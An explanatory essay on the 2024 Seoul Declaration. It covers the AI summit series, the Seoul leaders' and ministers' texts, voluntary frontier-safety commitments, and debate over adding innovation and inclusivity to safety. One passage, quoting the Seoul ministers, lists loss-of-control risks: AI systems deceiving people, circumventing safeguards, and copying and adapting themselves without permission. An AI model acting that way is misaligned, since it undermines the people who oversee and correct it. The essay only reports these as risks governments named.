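# The Seoul Declaration of 2024 and its three goals for AI governance: safety, innovation and inclusivity

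## The summits, the Seoul documents and the terms of the dispute

The Seoul Declaration is a short, non-binding statement on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted it on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. They named safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" that international discussions of AI governance should cover. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text and two companion documents. The first summit, held six months earlier, had focused on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, and people who follow the summits have since disagreed about whether broadening the goals helped or harmed that work.

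### The summit series

The first summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning roughly the most capable systems of the day. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the idea of such a meeting to 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. Concern in the UK about catastrophic risks dated from around 2012, but the debate on regulation had centred on bias and discrimination. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, doubts grew about whether the government's light-touch approach was enough. The countries at Bletchley agreed the first major declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.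 In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they promised to continue their work through "future international AI Safety Summits" and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Australia was one of more than 90 countries there (Australian government, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*). India held the five-day AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*), and Swissinfo (2026) names the United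 Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

*The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Bletchley participants wanted a follow-up summit every six months. Only the Seoul summit met that schedule. The next two gaps were about nine months and a year, and the Geneva summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

### Two days in Seoul and four texts

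President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK chaired the leaders' video meeting on 21 May. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) titled the session "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired one discussion on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience. A separate conference, the AI Global Forum, took place at the same venue that day with mostly the same people, and CSIS treats the two events almost as one.

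Four texts came out of those two days.

| Text | Date | Who stood behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | The leaders' statement on AI governance, with the three goals |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders | An annex to the Declaration, on cooperation in the science of AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 AI companies; the UK and South Korea announced them | Voluntary undertakings on severe risks |
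| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | A longer text with a part on each of the three goals |

The four documents are easy to mix up, partly because the ministers adopted the leaders' three goals within a day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) quotes Lee at the close of the summit crediting "27 nations and the EU" with having established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance. His description fits the Ministerial Statement but not the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU backed.

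The smaller group at Seoul had already met on the second day at Bletchley, when the same ten countries and the EU, listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), met leading AI companies to discuss model testing. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders referred to that session and said they wanted an international network to speed up the science of AI safety.

The company commitments differ from the other Seoul documents because no government is a party to them, and the leaders only "note" them in the Declaration. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company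 could not keep the risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

### What a text without legal force can do

In a non-binding declaration, governments state shared aims without taking on duties under international law. Parliaments do not have to ratify it, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. The wording usually shows that a declaration is non-binding. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "recognize", "support", "aim" and "look forward", but they never commit to a particular act by a particular date.

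Officials still take trouble over such texts. Before the Paris summit, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, classed the planned statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the secretariat still sent the statement to the member states' permanent representatives for approval, which it would have had little reason to do if the words had no effect.

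Among other effects, naming a goal can shape the next summit's agenda. The Bletchley governments said they would meet again, and South Korea and the UK then had to organise a meeting. Once leaders have named a goal, the next host can justify building sessions around it, and other governments have grounds to object if the host leaves it out.

Declarations also give officials agreed language. A negotiator who reuses a phrase that other governments have already accepted does not have to argue for it again. The Seoul leaders did this when they welcomed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a recent resolution of the UN General Assembly. The Australian government describes the later Paris statement as building, in turn, on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

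The last effect, probably the most important for frontier AI, is that people can check a public promise. The Seoul programme asked some participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. Journalists also checked. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but three of them had not yet given the UK's testing body that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

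The Seoul company commitments are even simpler to check, because a framework is either public or not. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the twelve were original signatories. The six original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

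A check of this kind only exposes a broken promise. Several people who welcomed the commitments said as much in statements collected in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, wrote that regulation would obviously have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic law. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. None of the three treated the voluntary text as sufficient, though Garfinkel put more weight than the others on what publicity alone could achieve.

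### Frontier AI, frontier risk and the institutes that test for it

The governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. The companies in Seoul included only the general-purpose models in their definition. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules could therefore count as frontier AI under the Bletchley definition but fall outside the commitments the companies made six months later. Under both definitions the threshold changes as AI advances, so a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify two years later.

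Frontier risk is the danger of severe or catastrophic harm from such systems, and its two main sources are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. The ministers in Seoul gave the example of a model that gives meaningful assistance to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons. Loss of control is when the system itself acts against what people intend, even without a malicious user. The ministers listed deception, the circumvention of safeguards, and a system copying and adapting itself without human permission. The Bletchley governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from both sources, and said that part of the difficulty is that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

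Many harms from AI are not frontier risks in this sense. For example, a biased system that screens job applicants can do damage with quite modest technology. The Bletchley governments acknowledged harms in housing, employment and justice, but also singled out the frontier for particular concern. Nobody at either summit maintained that AI had only one kind of risk, so the dispute about Seoul is over which risks to prioritise.

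An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The UK and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit. CSIS reports that by the end of the Seoul summit Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. An institute is not necessarily a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the UK set one up to monitor risks while it refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI. Its testers therefore depended on companies for access to models, and the missing pre-release access of April 2024 shows that companies may not provide it.

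### Two ways to earn acceptance

A distinction from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf makes the argument over the three goals easier to follow. His paper on legitimacy beyond the nation state, *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004), starts from the point that rule needs justifying when it goes against the preferences or interests of the people it affects. Rulers can justify it by appealing to what the people collectively prefer (input legitimacy) or to the interests that the people share (output legitimacy). Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) links input legitimacy to Abraham Lincoln's phrase government "by the people" and output legitimacy to "for the people".

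If the tenants of a building vote to ban barbecues on the balconies, the ban has input legitimacy. A tenant who voted against it may still obey it because everyone had a say. A laboratory that tests tap water, by contrast, has output legitimacy. Hardly anyone has a say in how it does the tests, but people accept its judgement because the water does not make them ill.

Scharpf argues that within a nation state the two kinds of justification complement and strengthen each other. There is no guarantee that they will do so elsewhere. Vivien Schmidt observes in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) that scholars of the European Union have mostly written about them as a trade-off. She adds a third category, "throughput", for the quality of the process in between, meaning how open and accountable it is and whether it consults people. Counting seats alone does not measure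 this quality, because a delegation can attend a meeting whose text others have already written.

Suppose a town appoints five engineers to build a flood wall. Neighbourhoods without a seat complain, and the town gives each of them one. More residents now accept the board, which raises its input legitimacy. But the new members also want to discuss parking and playgrounds, and the wall falls behind schedule, which lowers the board's output legitimacy. Adding seats can also raise output legitimacy. If the wall has to cross land whose owners refuse to cooperate with a board that excludes them, the town needs the extra seats to get the wall built.

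The distinction needs some care when applied to the summits, because Scharpf was writing about governments that can compel people, and a summit cannot compel anyone. Acceptance here means that governments and companies attend, endorse a text and then act on it. This acceptance is arguably more important for a summit than for a state, which can fall back on enforcement. Governments can also disagree about what the output should be. Given the purpose the UK set for the first summit, output means progress on frontier risk, and time spent on other subjects detracts from that unless it brings in partners whose help is needed. A government that came mainly for access to AI and its benefits would count the wider agenda as part of the output.

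President Yoon presented the expansion to innovation and inclusivity as an opportunity to consolidate efforts and promote AI governance globally. Critics answered that the extra topics took attention, time or commitment away from frontier risk, when there were already many general meetings on AI. Allen and Adamson thought that this criticism "has some merit", but still counted the growth of the safety institutes and their planned network as substantive results of the Seoul summit. The dispute is over whether naming three goals broadened acceptance of the summits, weakened their focus on frontier risk, or both.

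## What the Declaration says and how it differs from Bletchley

The Seoul Declaration has nine numbered paragraphs and 682 words, about three-fifths the length of the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government published the official text as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Declaration introduces the three goals in its second paragraph and repeats them in paragraphs 5, 6, 7 and 9.

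### The nine paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the leaders "affirm our common dedication" to international cooperation and dialogue on AI, citing the technology's "unprecedented advancements" and its impact on economies and societies. They do not mention danger at this point.

In paragraph 2, the one people argue about, the leaders "recognize that AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals", "building on the work laid out" at Bletchley. They add that international discussions of AI governance should cover all three because AI brings a broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges. By using the word "recognize", the leaders presented the three goals as an existing fact about AI governance rather than a decision they had just made. Since they referred to international discussions in general, their advice on its face applies to any body that takes up the subject, not only to the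 summits.

In paragraph 3, the leaders recognise the importance of "interoperability" between countries' frameworks, meaning that different national rules should work together. For example, a company that has tested a model for one government could use the same results to satisfy another. The frameworks should follow a risk-based approach, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater, and should both "maximize the benefits" and "address the broad range of risks".

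The leaders then say they "continue to focus on supporting" the use of the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, drew up the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in 2023 as a voluntary list of eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI. All seven G7 countries were among the ten at Seoul, so most of these leaders were endorsing a code their own governments had helped to write. The code did come into use, though the G7 deserves more of the credit for this than the Seoul summit. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring who had adopted the code, and a first round of voluntary reporting, launched in February 2025, produced 25 reports. The OECD (2026) released a simpler version of the framework in May 2026, and more than fifty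 organisations pledged to report under it.

The word "frontier" appears in only one sentence of the Declaration, the last in paragraph 3. In it, the leaders recognise "the particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI and, "in this regard, note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The leaders "support" one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". This wording is broad enough to cover the EU's AI Office, which is more than a testing laboratory. They also "strive to promote" joint safety research and "welcome" the Statement of Intent. No other paragraph names a kind of institution that the participants were building, and the text contains nothing as concrete on innovation.

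In paragraph 5 the leaders call for more cooperation to advance the three goals. They say AI should help with the world's greatest challenges and with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Cooperation should protect democratic values, the rule of law, human rights and privacy. It should also bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries", the gaps between people who have the connections, computers and skills to use the technology and those who do not. The Bletchley Declaration, agreed by governments including China and Saudi Arabia, mentions human rights but not democracy or the rule of law. The smaller, more like-minded group at Seoul could agree on those words more easily.

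In paragraph 6, the leaders advocate for governance frameworks that foster "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems". These frameworks should encourage a "virtuous cycle" between human creativity and AI, and promote socio-cultural, linguistic and gender diversity. They should also promote environmentally sustainable technology and infrastructure throughout an AI system's life. The leaders in Seoul thus treated AI as a possible burden on the environment, whereas governments at Bletchley had mentioned climate and clean energy only as fields where AI could be useful.

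In paragraph 7, the Seoul Declaration affirms the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration", in which companies, academics and civil society groups work alongside governments. Because AI will affect all states, the leaders promise that they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance". This is stronger than the Bletchley Declaration, which said only that governments "should endeavour" to involve many kinds of partner where appropriate. Computer Weekly highlighted the change in its report on the summit. However, the Seoul Declaration promises stakeholders a role in conversations but not in decisions, and it does not specify who they are or when they will be included.

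In paragraph 8, the leaders "aim to strengthen" cooperation through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. They acknowledge a "Friends Group" of countries that back the Hiroshima process. They welcome the UN talks on a Global Digital Compact and look forward to the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

In the same paragraph, the Seoul leaders welcome the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024, after the United States had led the drafting and more than 120 other countries had backed it, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The leaders credit it with a shared global understanding of the need for safeguards and the "imperative to develop, deploy, and use AI for good". The resolution leans heavily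 towards development. In its first operative paragraph the Assembly resolves to bridge the digital divides, and it asks for funding, training and technology for developing countries.

In paragraph 9, the leaders look ahead to the summit in France and acknowledge the value of "AI Summit dialogues" as a forum which "facilitates AI safety, innovation and inclusivity". This name drops the word "Safety" from "AI Safety Summits", the term the Bletchley governments had used.

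### What the verbs commit anyone to

Most of the Declaration's verbs are mild. Recognising, acknowledging or affirming the importance of something commits a government to nothing. "Support", "advocate", "call for" and "aim" indicate a direction but not how far anyone will go. The strongest wording is the "will" in paragraph 7, the only place where the leaders say outright that they are going to do something, and they use it for inclusion, whereas on safety research they only "strive".

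The weakest verb is "note". The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defines both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The decision applies to UN documents and does not bind a summit, but officials from the same foreign ministries work on both kinds of text. The Seoul leaders also used a warmer verb in the same document, where they "welcome" the Statement of Intent, the OECD principles and the UN resolution.

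The leaders did not endorse the company commitments, the most specific promises about frontier risk made in Seoul, although the UK and South Korea had announced them as a success of the summit. They gave no reason. One plausible explanation is that the companies were to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and the declaration's eleven signatories may not have wanted to endorse thresholds that nobody had yet written.

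The Bletchley Declaration uses firmer language than the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's copy uses "we resolve" four times, including once to intensify cooperation on the risks of frontier AI and once to support a scientific network on frontier AI safety. It also calls a deeper understanding of these risks "especially urgent". The Seoul Declaration uses neither "resolve" nor any form of "urgent". Both declarations are non-binding, so the difference is one of tone, but tone is a large part of what governments can offer in a text without legal force.

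### The annex on safety science

The annexed *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) adds 431 words on that subject alone. It starts from the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" for policy. The leaders intend to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio led, to guide and align their policies.

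The practical part lists steps that the institutes might take together. They could share information about models, including their capabilities and risks. They could monitor harms and safety incidents, and exchange or jointly create tests, data sets and the criteria for judging results. The leaders also mention shared technical resources and good security practices for research. Without common tests, two institutes could use different questions and pass marks to test the same model for its ability to help a hacker. If they reached opposite conclusions, nobody could tell which result to trust.

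The leaders hedged this list too. The steps "may include" these things, and the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur three times in the annex. The planned network of institutes is only a "shared ambition". Even so, an official at a new institute could base a work plan on the annex, but not on the nine paragraphs above it.

The annex's wording bears on the dispute over the goals. The leaders do not use the word "frontier" and refer instead to safety for "commercially and publicly available AI systems", a phrase that also occurs in paragraph 6 of the Declaration. The phrase presumably excludes military systems. Read literally, it also excludes models that a company has built but not yet released, which are the ones that pre-release tests are for. The annex covers these models indirectly, because in it the leaders acknowledge the statement from the Bletchley session on model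 testing. According to the UK government's record of that session, the participants held that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed".

The leaders also affirm in the annex that "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This is the closest either text comes to explaining how two of the three goals relate.

### Counting the words

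Word counts give a rough measure of how the emphasis changed between the two summits. The table covers the body of each declaration, excluding titles, the list of countries at the end of the Bletchley text, and the Seoul annex. The rates are more useful than the raw counts because the Seoul text is much shorter.

| Word or stem | Bletchley (1,135 words) | Seoul (682 words) | Bletchley, per 1,000 words | Seoul, per 1,000 words |
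|---|---|---|---|---|
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| safety | 12 | 8 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| innovat- | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| inclusiv- | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

From Bletchley to Seoul, the rate for "innovat-" roughly quadrupled, while the rate for "frontier" fell by more than half and for "risk" by nearly two-thirds. The rate for "inclusiv-" rose much less, and its count fell by one. The rate for "safety" hardly changed, but three of its eight uses at Seoul are in proper names such as "AI Safety Summit", compared with one of twelve at Bletchley. Excluding those names, the rate fell from 9.7 at Bletchley to 7.3 at Seoul.

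The Seoul Declaration uses words beginning with "innovat-" five times and words beginning with "inclusiv-" five times. They always appear together, in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or "safe, innovative and inclusive", which is spread across five paragraphs. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, applies "inclusive" to economic growth, ways of working, AI itself, a research network and a global dialogue. The Seoul counts therefore reflect a repeated phrase and are not evidence that the leaders had more to say about innovation or inclusion, neither of which they defined.

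Leaving out the annex also affects the result. In the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website, the annex directly follows paragraph 9 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), and there is a fair case for treating the two as one document. Together they have 1,113 words, almost the same as Bletchley, so the raw counts become comparable. "Safety" then appears 22 times at Seoul against 12 at Bletchley, but "risk" appears only 5 times against 18, and "frontier" 2 times against 8. With or without the annex, the Seoul leaders wrote a good deal about safety and much less about the dangers of AI.

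These counts are so small that one more "frontier" in the Seoul Declaration would have raised its rate by half, and the fall in "catastrophic" comes from a single sentence. Two of the four uses of "risk" at Seoul are in "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation rather than a particular danger. The counts also don't show why something was left out. The leaders said that they were building on Bletchley, and they may have seen no need to repeat a definition that all of them had accepted six months before. Companies and ministers wrote about frontier risk at length in the other Seoul documents, and the counts don't measure what governments later did about it.

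### From surroundings to goals

Commentators differ on how much the Seoul text changed. Computer Weekly judged that it mostly repeated Bletchley, with some additions such as interoperability. CSIS reported that the summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of leading AI executives, treats the explicit addition of innovation as an early sign that the consensus was shifting from safety towards opportunity.

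Computer Weekly's reading better describes the subjects of the two texts. The Bletchley Declaration had already covered innovation and inclusion. The governments at Bletchley wanted AI to serve everyone "in an inclusive manner in our countries and globally", and they supported policies to help developing countries build their ability to use AI. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". The Seoul wording on risks is slightly tougher, since to "address" them is more than to take them into account.

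The Seoul Declaration gave innovation and inclusivity a higher rank than they had at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration treated innovation as something that other international efforts already promoted, and as a quality that regulation ought to have. It treated inclusion partly as an aim and partly as a way of working. Its list of next steps, headed "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk", had two items: a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and national policies based on that understanding. The Seoul Declaration made innovation and inclusivity goals in their own right, in the same sentence and with the same grammar as safety. This was a bigger change for innovation, which had ranked below inclusion at Bletchley. Safety still comes first each time the Seoul Declaration lists the three, but the text never says that the order matters.

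The second change is that the Seoul Declaration omits Bletchley's long paragraph defining frontier AI and describing its dangers, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. The Bletchley Declaration also said that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and it named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. The Seoul Declaration made a small gain by extending the responsibility to those who deploy frontier AI, but it did not say what the responsibility was for.

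The Seoul Declaration leaves the description of frontier risk to the documents it cites, which makes it easy for later texts to omit. Officials drafting the next text tend to borrow the words in front of them, and the three goals fit into one line that is easy to copy. The omission can be defended, because a reader who follows the references will find frontier risk there. Besides Bletchley, the Declaration cites the Hiroshima code, which describes the dangers in more detail than either declaration. The code's first action lists risks that developers should pay attention to, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that make copies of themselves.

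### What "inter-related" leaves open

The leaders called the goals "inter-related" but did not explain how. The word could mean that the goals support one another, as when people adopt a technology sooner because they trust it. It could equally mean that they conflict, as with a household's spending and saving, where more of one usually means less of the other. A day later, the ministers called the three "inter-related priorities" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

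The three goals can conflict, so governments need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a government forbids companies to release a new frontier model until its safety institute has spent three months testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. This requirement serves safety, but it may slow innovation, because the developer loses time to competitors abroad and other firms have to wait before they can build on the model. It may also delay access in poorer countries, where a health ministry had hoped to use the model in clinics that have no doctor.

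A supporter of the rule could begin with paragraph 3, on the particular responsibility of frontier developers. The Hiroshima code, which the leaders support in the same paragraph, recommends tests at several stages and "in particular before deployment". Paragraph 4 favours the institutes that would carry out the test, and the annex acknowledges the Bletchley statement on assessing models before release. Paragraph 6 approves of risk-based regulation, and a rule that applies only to the most capable models is a good example. The supporter could also cite paragraph 8 on the need for safeguards. The draft UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) also encourages countries to test for risks before deployment.

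The developer would start from paragraph 2, which gives innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, and could cite many of the same texts. In paragraph 3 the leaders want to maximise benefits and make national rules fit together, and the developer would argue that a three-month wait that no other country imposes does neither. The ninth action in the Hiroshima code asks companies to prioritise AI for health, education and the climate. Paragraph 5 calls for practical applications and for closing the digital divide, and paragraph 6 for innovative and inclusive ecosystems. The health ministry could add, citing paragraph 7, that nobody had included it in the conversation. In paragraph 8 the leaders speak of an imperative to deploy AI for good. The developer could also quote the draft UN resolution, which says the standard for safe AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation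 and equitable access to its benefits.

Inclusivity can also be a reason to test models before release, because a poorer country without its own safety institute depends on other countries to find out whether a model is dangerous. At the Bletchley session on testing, governments planned to share their test results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be deployed, and to help developing countries build the capacity to test. A health ministry might reasonably prefer a tested model, even if it arrived three months late.

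Several texts that the leaders mention set limits that put safety or rights before release. The company commitments rule out deploying a model above the developer's own risk threshold. The Hiroshima code tells organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The draft UN resolution asks countries to stop using systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. But these limits apply once someone has judged a risk to be too high, and the government in the example requires a test because nobody yet knows how high the risk is. None of the three texts settles how long a company or clinic should have to wait while the risk is tested.

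Ten governments and the EU had good reasons to leave open how to resolve conflicts between the goals. Their laws differed, and the UK had so far chosen not to regulate frontier AI development. A rule for conflicts would have forced the leaders to settle questions their parliaments were still debating, and a non-binding text could not have enforced the rule. The annex also offers a way to reduce these conflicts. If institutes share tests and accept each other's results, a developer waits for one round of testing instead of ten.

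The open question makes it harder to hold a government to its word. A government can accurately cite the Seoul Declaration whether it introduces the three-month test or abolishes it, so nobody can use paragraph 2 to show that it broke a promise. It is easier to hold the leaders to paragraphs 4 and 7, because outsiders can check whether an institute exists and who took part in discussions.

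## The case that the three goals made the summits more legitimate

### From five Korean principles to three goals

For twenty months before the Seoul summit, the South Korean government had been promoting much of what became the three goals. President Yoon gave the first of several speeches on the subject at New York University in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. In the *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, he called for a new "digital order" based on freedom, solidarity and human rights. He mentioned risk only briefly, but he warned against letting digital technology widen the divide among nations and promised that Korea would share its achievements with people in developing countries.

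Yoon asked for much more in Paris the following June. His *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum* (2023) propose rules of digital ethics, with strict sanctions for anyone who breaks them, and a new international organisation to write the rules under UN leadership. The Seoul Declaration includes neither the sanctions nor the organisation.

Korea then put its ideas into a charter, the Digital Bill of Rights. Yoon previewed it in New York on 21 September 2023, in another *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023), and the science ministry published all 28 articles four days later. The government meant the charter to be a foundation for later laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MSIT Digital Rights Charter*. Its five principles were freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. On innovation, Yoon wanted the state to train people,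 invest in research and remove "ineffective regulations that stifle innovation". On solidarity, he called for help for the "Digital South", his name for countries where few people have or use digital technology. He had already announced a US$30 million project for Southeast Asia.

Yoon presented the five principles by video to the leaders at Bletchley Park that November, as The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders* reports. The table compares the principles with the three goals set the following May. Its middle column draws on the charter summary in Digital Watch's *South Korea’s Digital Bill of Right*.

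| Principle of 2023 | What it covered in the charter | What became of it in the Seoul Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Dignity, free expression, control of personal data | Dropped as a goal; paragraph 5 has a mention of fundamental freedoms and privacy |
| Fairness | Equal opportunity, evenly shared benefits, action against monopolies | Mostly merged into inclusivity; monopolies dropped |
| Safety | Reliable technology, privacy, false information, protection of children | Kept by name, with frontier AI and safety institutes added |
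| Innovation | Freedom to innovate, public support, regulation that respects private autonomy | Kept by name |
| Solidarity (in the charter, "human well-being") | Help for countries with less access, global rules, care for the environment | Renamed; the divide between countries now comes under inclusivity |

Inclusivity was not one of the five principles, but Korean officials already used the idea. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the charter aimed for "digitally inclusive prosperity". A month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft (2024) described the government's vision for AI as responsible, inclusive and sustainable. It is more surprising that the principle of freedom was dropped, because Yoon had put it first in every version, and he gave no reason for the change. Perhaps the hosts expected some ministers to object to the word, since the group included Saudi Arabia and the United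 Arab Emirates.

Korea's contribution to the three goals is clearest for innovation and for the decision to put all three side by side. Most of the evidence that the goals were Korean comes from Korean officials, who had an interest in taking the credit. The UK had taken up safety before Korea did, and the governments at Bletchley had already written of inclusion. The British government had its own reasons to favour inclusion, since at the first summit it had announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, as Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) notes.

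### How the hosts justified the wider agenda

Yoon himself recalled the speeches and the charter in his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and said the summit would "expand the scope of our discussion". He said safety would limit AI's harm to society and democracy, and he announced a Korean safety institute. Innovation, through free and open research, would bring growth and help with climate change. Inclusivity meant that everyone should benefit "regardless of where they live and how much they earn". He also thought that AI could not keep advancing without inclusivity.

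Yoon named two dangers, the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes (realistic forged video or sound). He did not mention weapons or loss of control. His idea of safety covered a wider and milder range of harms than the UK's had at Bletchley.

The day before, Yoon's deputy national security adviser, Wang Yun-jong, had told the press that participants would discuss both the risks of AI and its positive aspects "in a balanced manner" (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). Wang expected the leaders to name the three goals as ingredients for realising AI's full potential. On that account, safety is one means to a larger end. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that Yoon closed the leaders' session by saying they had agreed that risks and opportunities must be balanced. Balance implies tension, so the Korean hosts apparently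 expected some conflict between the goals, though the leaders wrote only that the goals were "inter-related".

Yoon and Sunak argued for the agenda in a joint newspaper article on 20 May, titled "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". In a race to the bottom, countries loosen their rules one after another to attract business. The two leaders wrote that "significant gaps still remain" in the governance of AI (quoted in The Japan Times, 2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* summarises the article goal by goal. On innovation, which came first, they recommended public investment in computing and research, and restraint in regulating start-ups. On safety, they promised to press companies on how they assess and respond to risk. On inclusiveness, they hoped to work with various partners against poverty and climate change.

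The title suggests a better argument for inclusion than the text does. To keep companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest, a standard has to hold in many countries, including those that have no AI industry yet. Yoon and Sunak did not state this argument explicitly, and light rules for start-ups are a little at odds with a warning about a race to the bottom.

The presidential office also welcomed the wider agenda, saying it had made the series the only summit-level platform for comprehensive AI governance. Yoon stressed that leaders had adopted the Seoul text, whereas he described the Bletchley agreement as ministerial. However, far fewer countries adopted the Seoul text, and higher rank alone adds little to the input legitimacy of a text that purports to cover all states.

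### A forum, a pledge and a chip industry

Innovation and inclusivity still needed content after they were named as goals, and Korea tried to supply some through the AI Global Forum, the conference held beside the ministers' meeting on 22 May. Yoon had proposed the forum in 2023, and at Bletchley he had presented it as a way to support a new international organisation within the UN. Its purpose was more modest by the time it met. Foreign minister Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum*, described it as a "multi-stakeholder platform" and did not mention a new organisation. He worried that a patchwork of national rules makes compliance complicated for companies and leaves people unsure of their rights.

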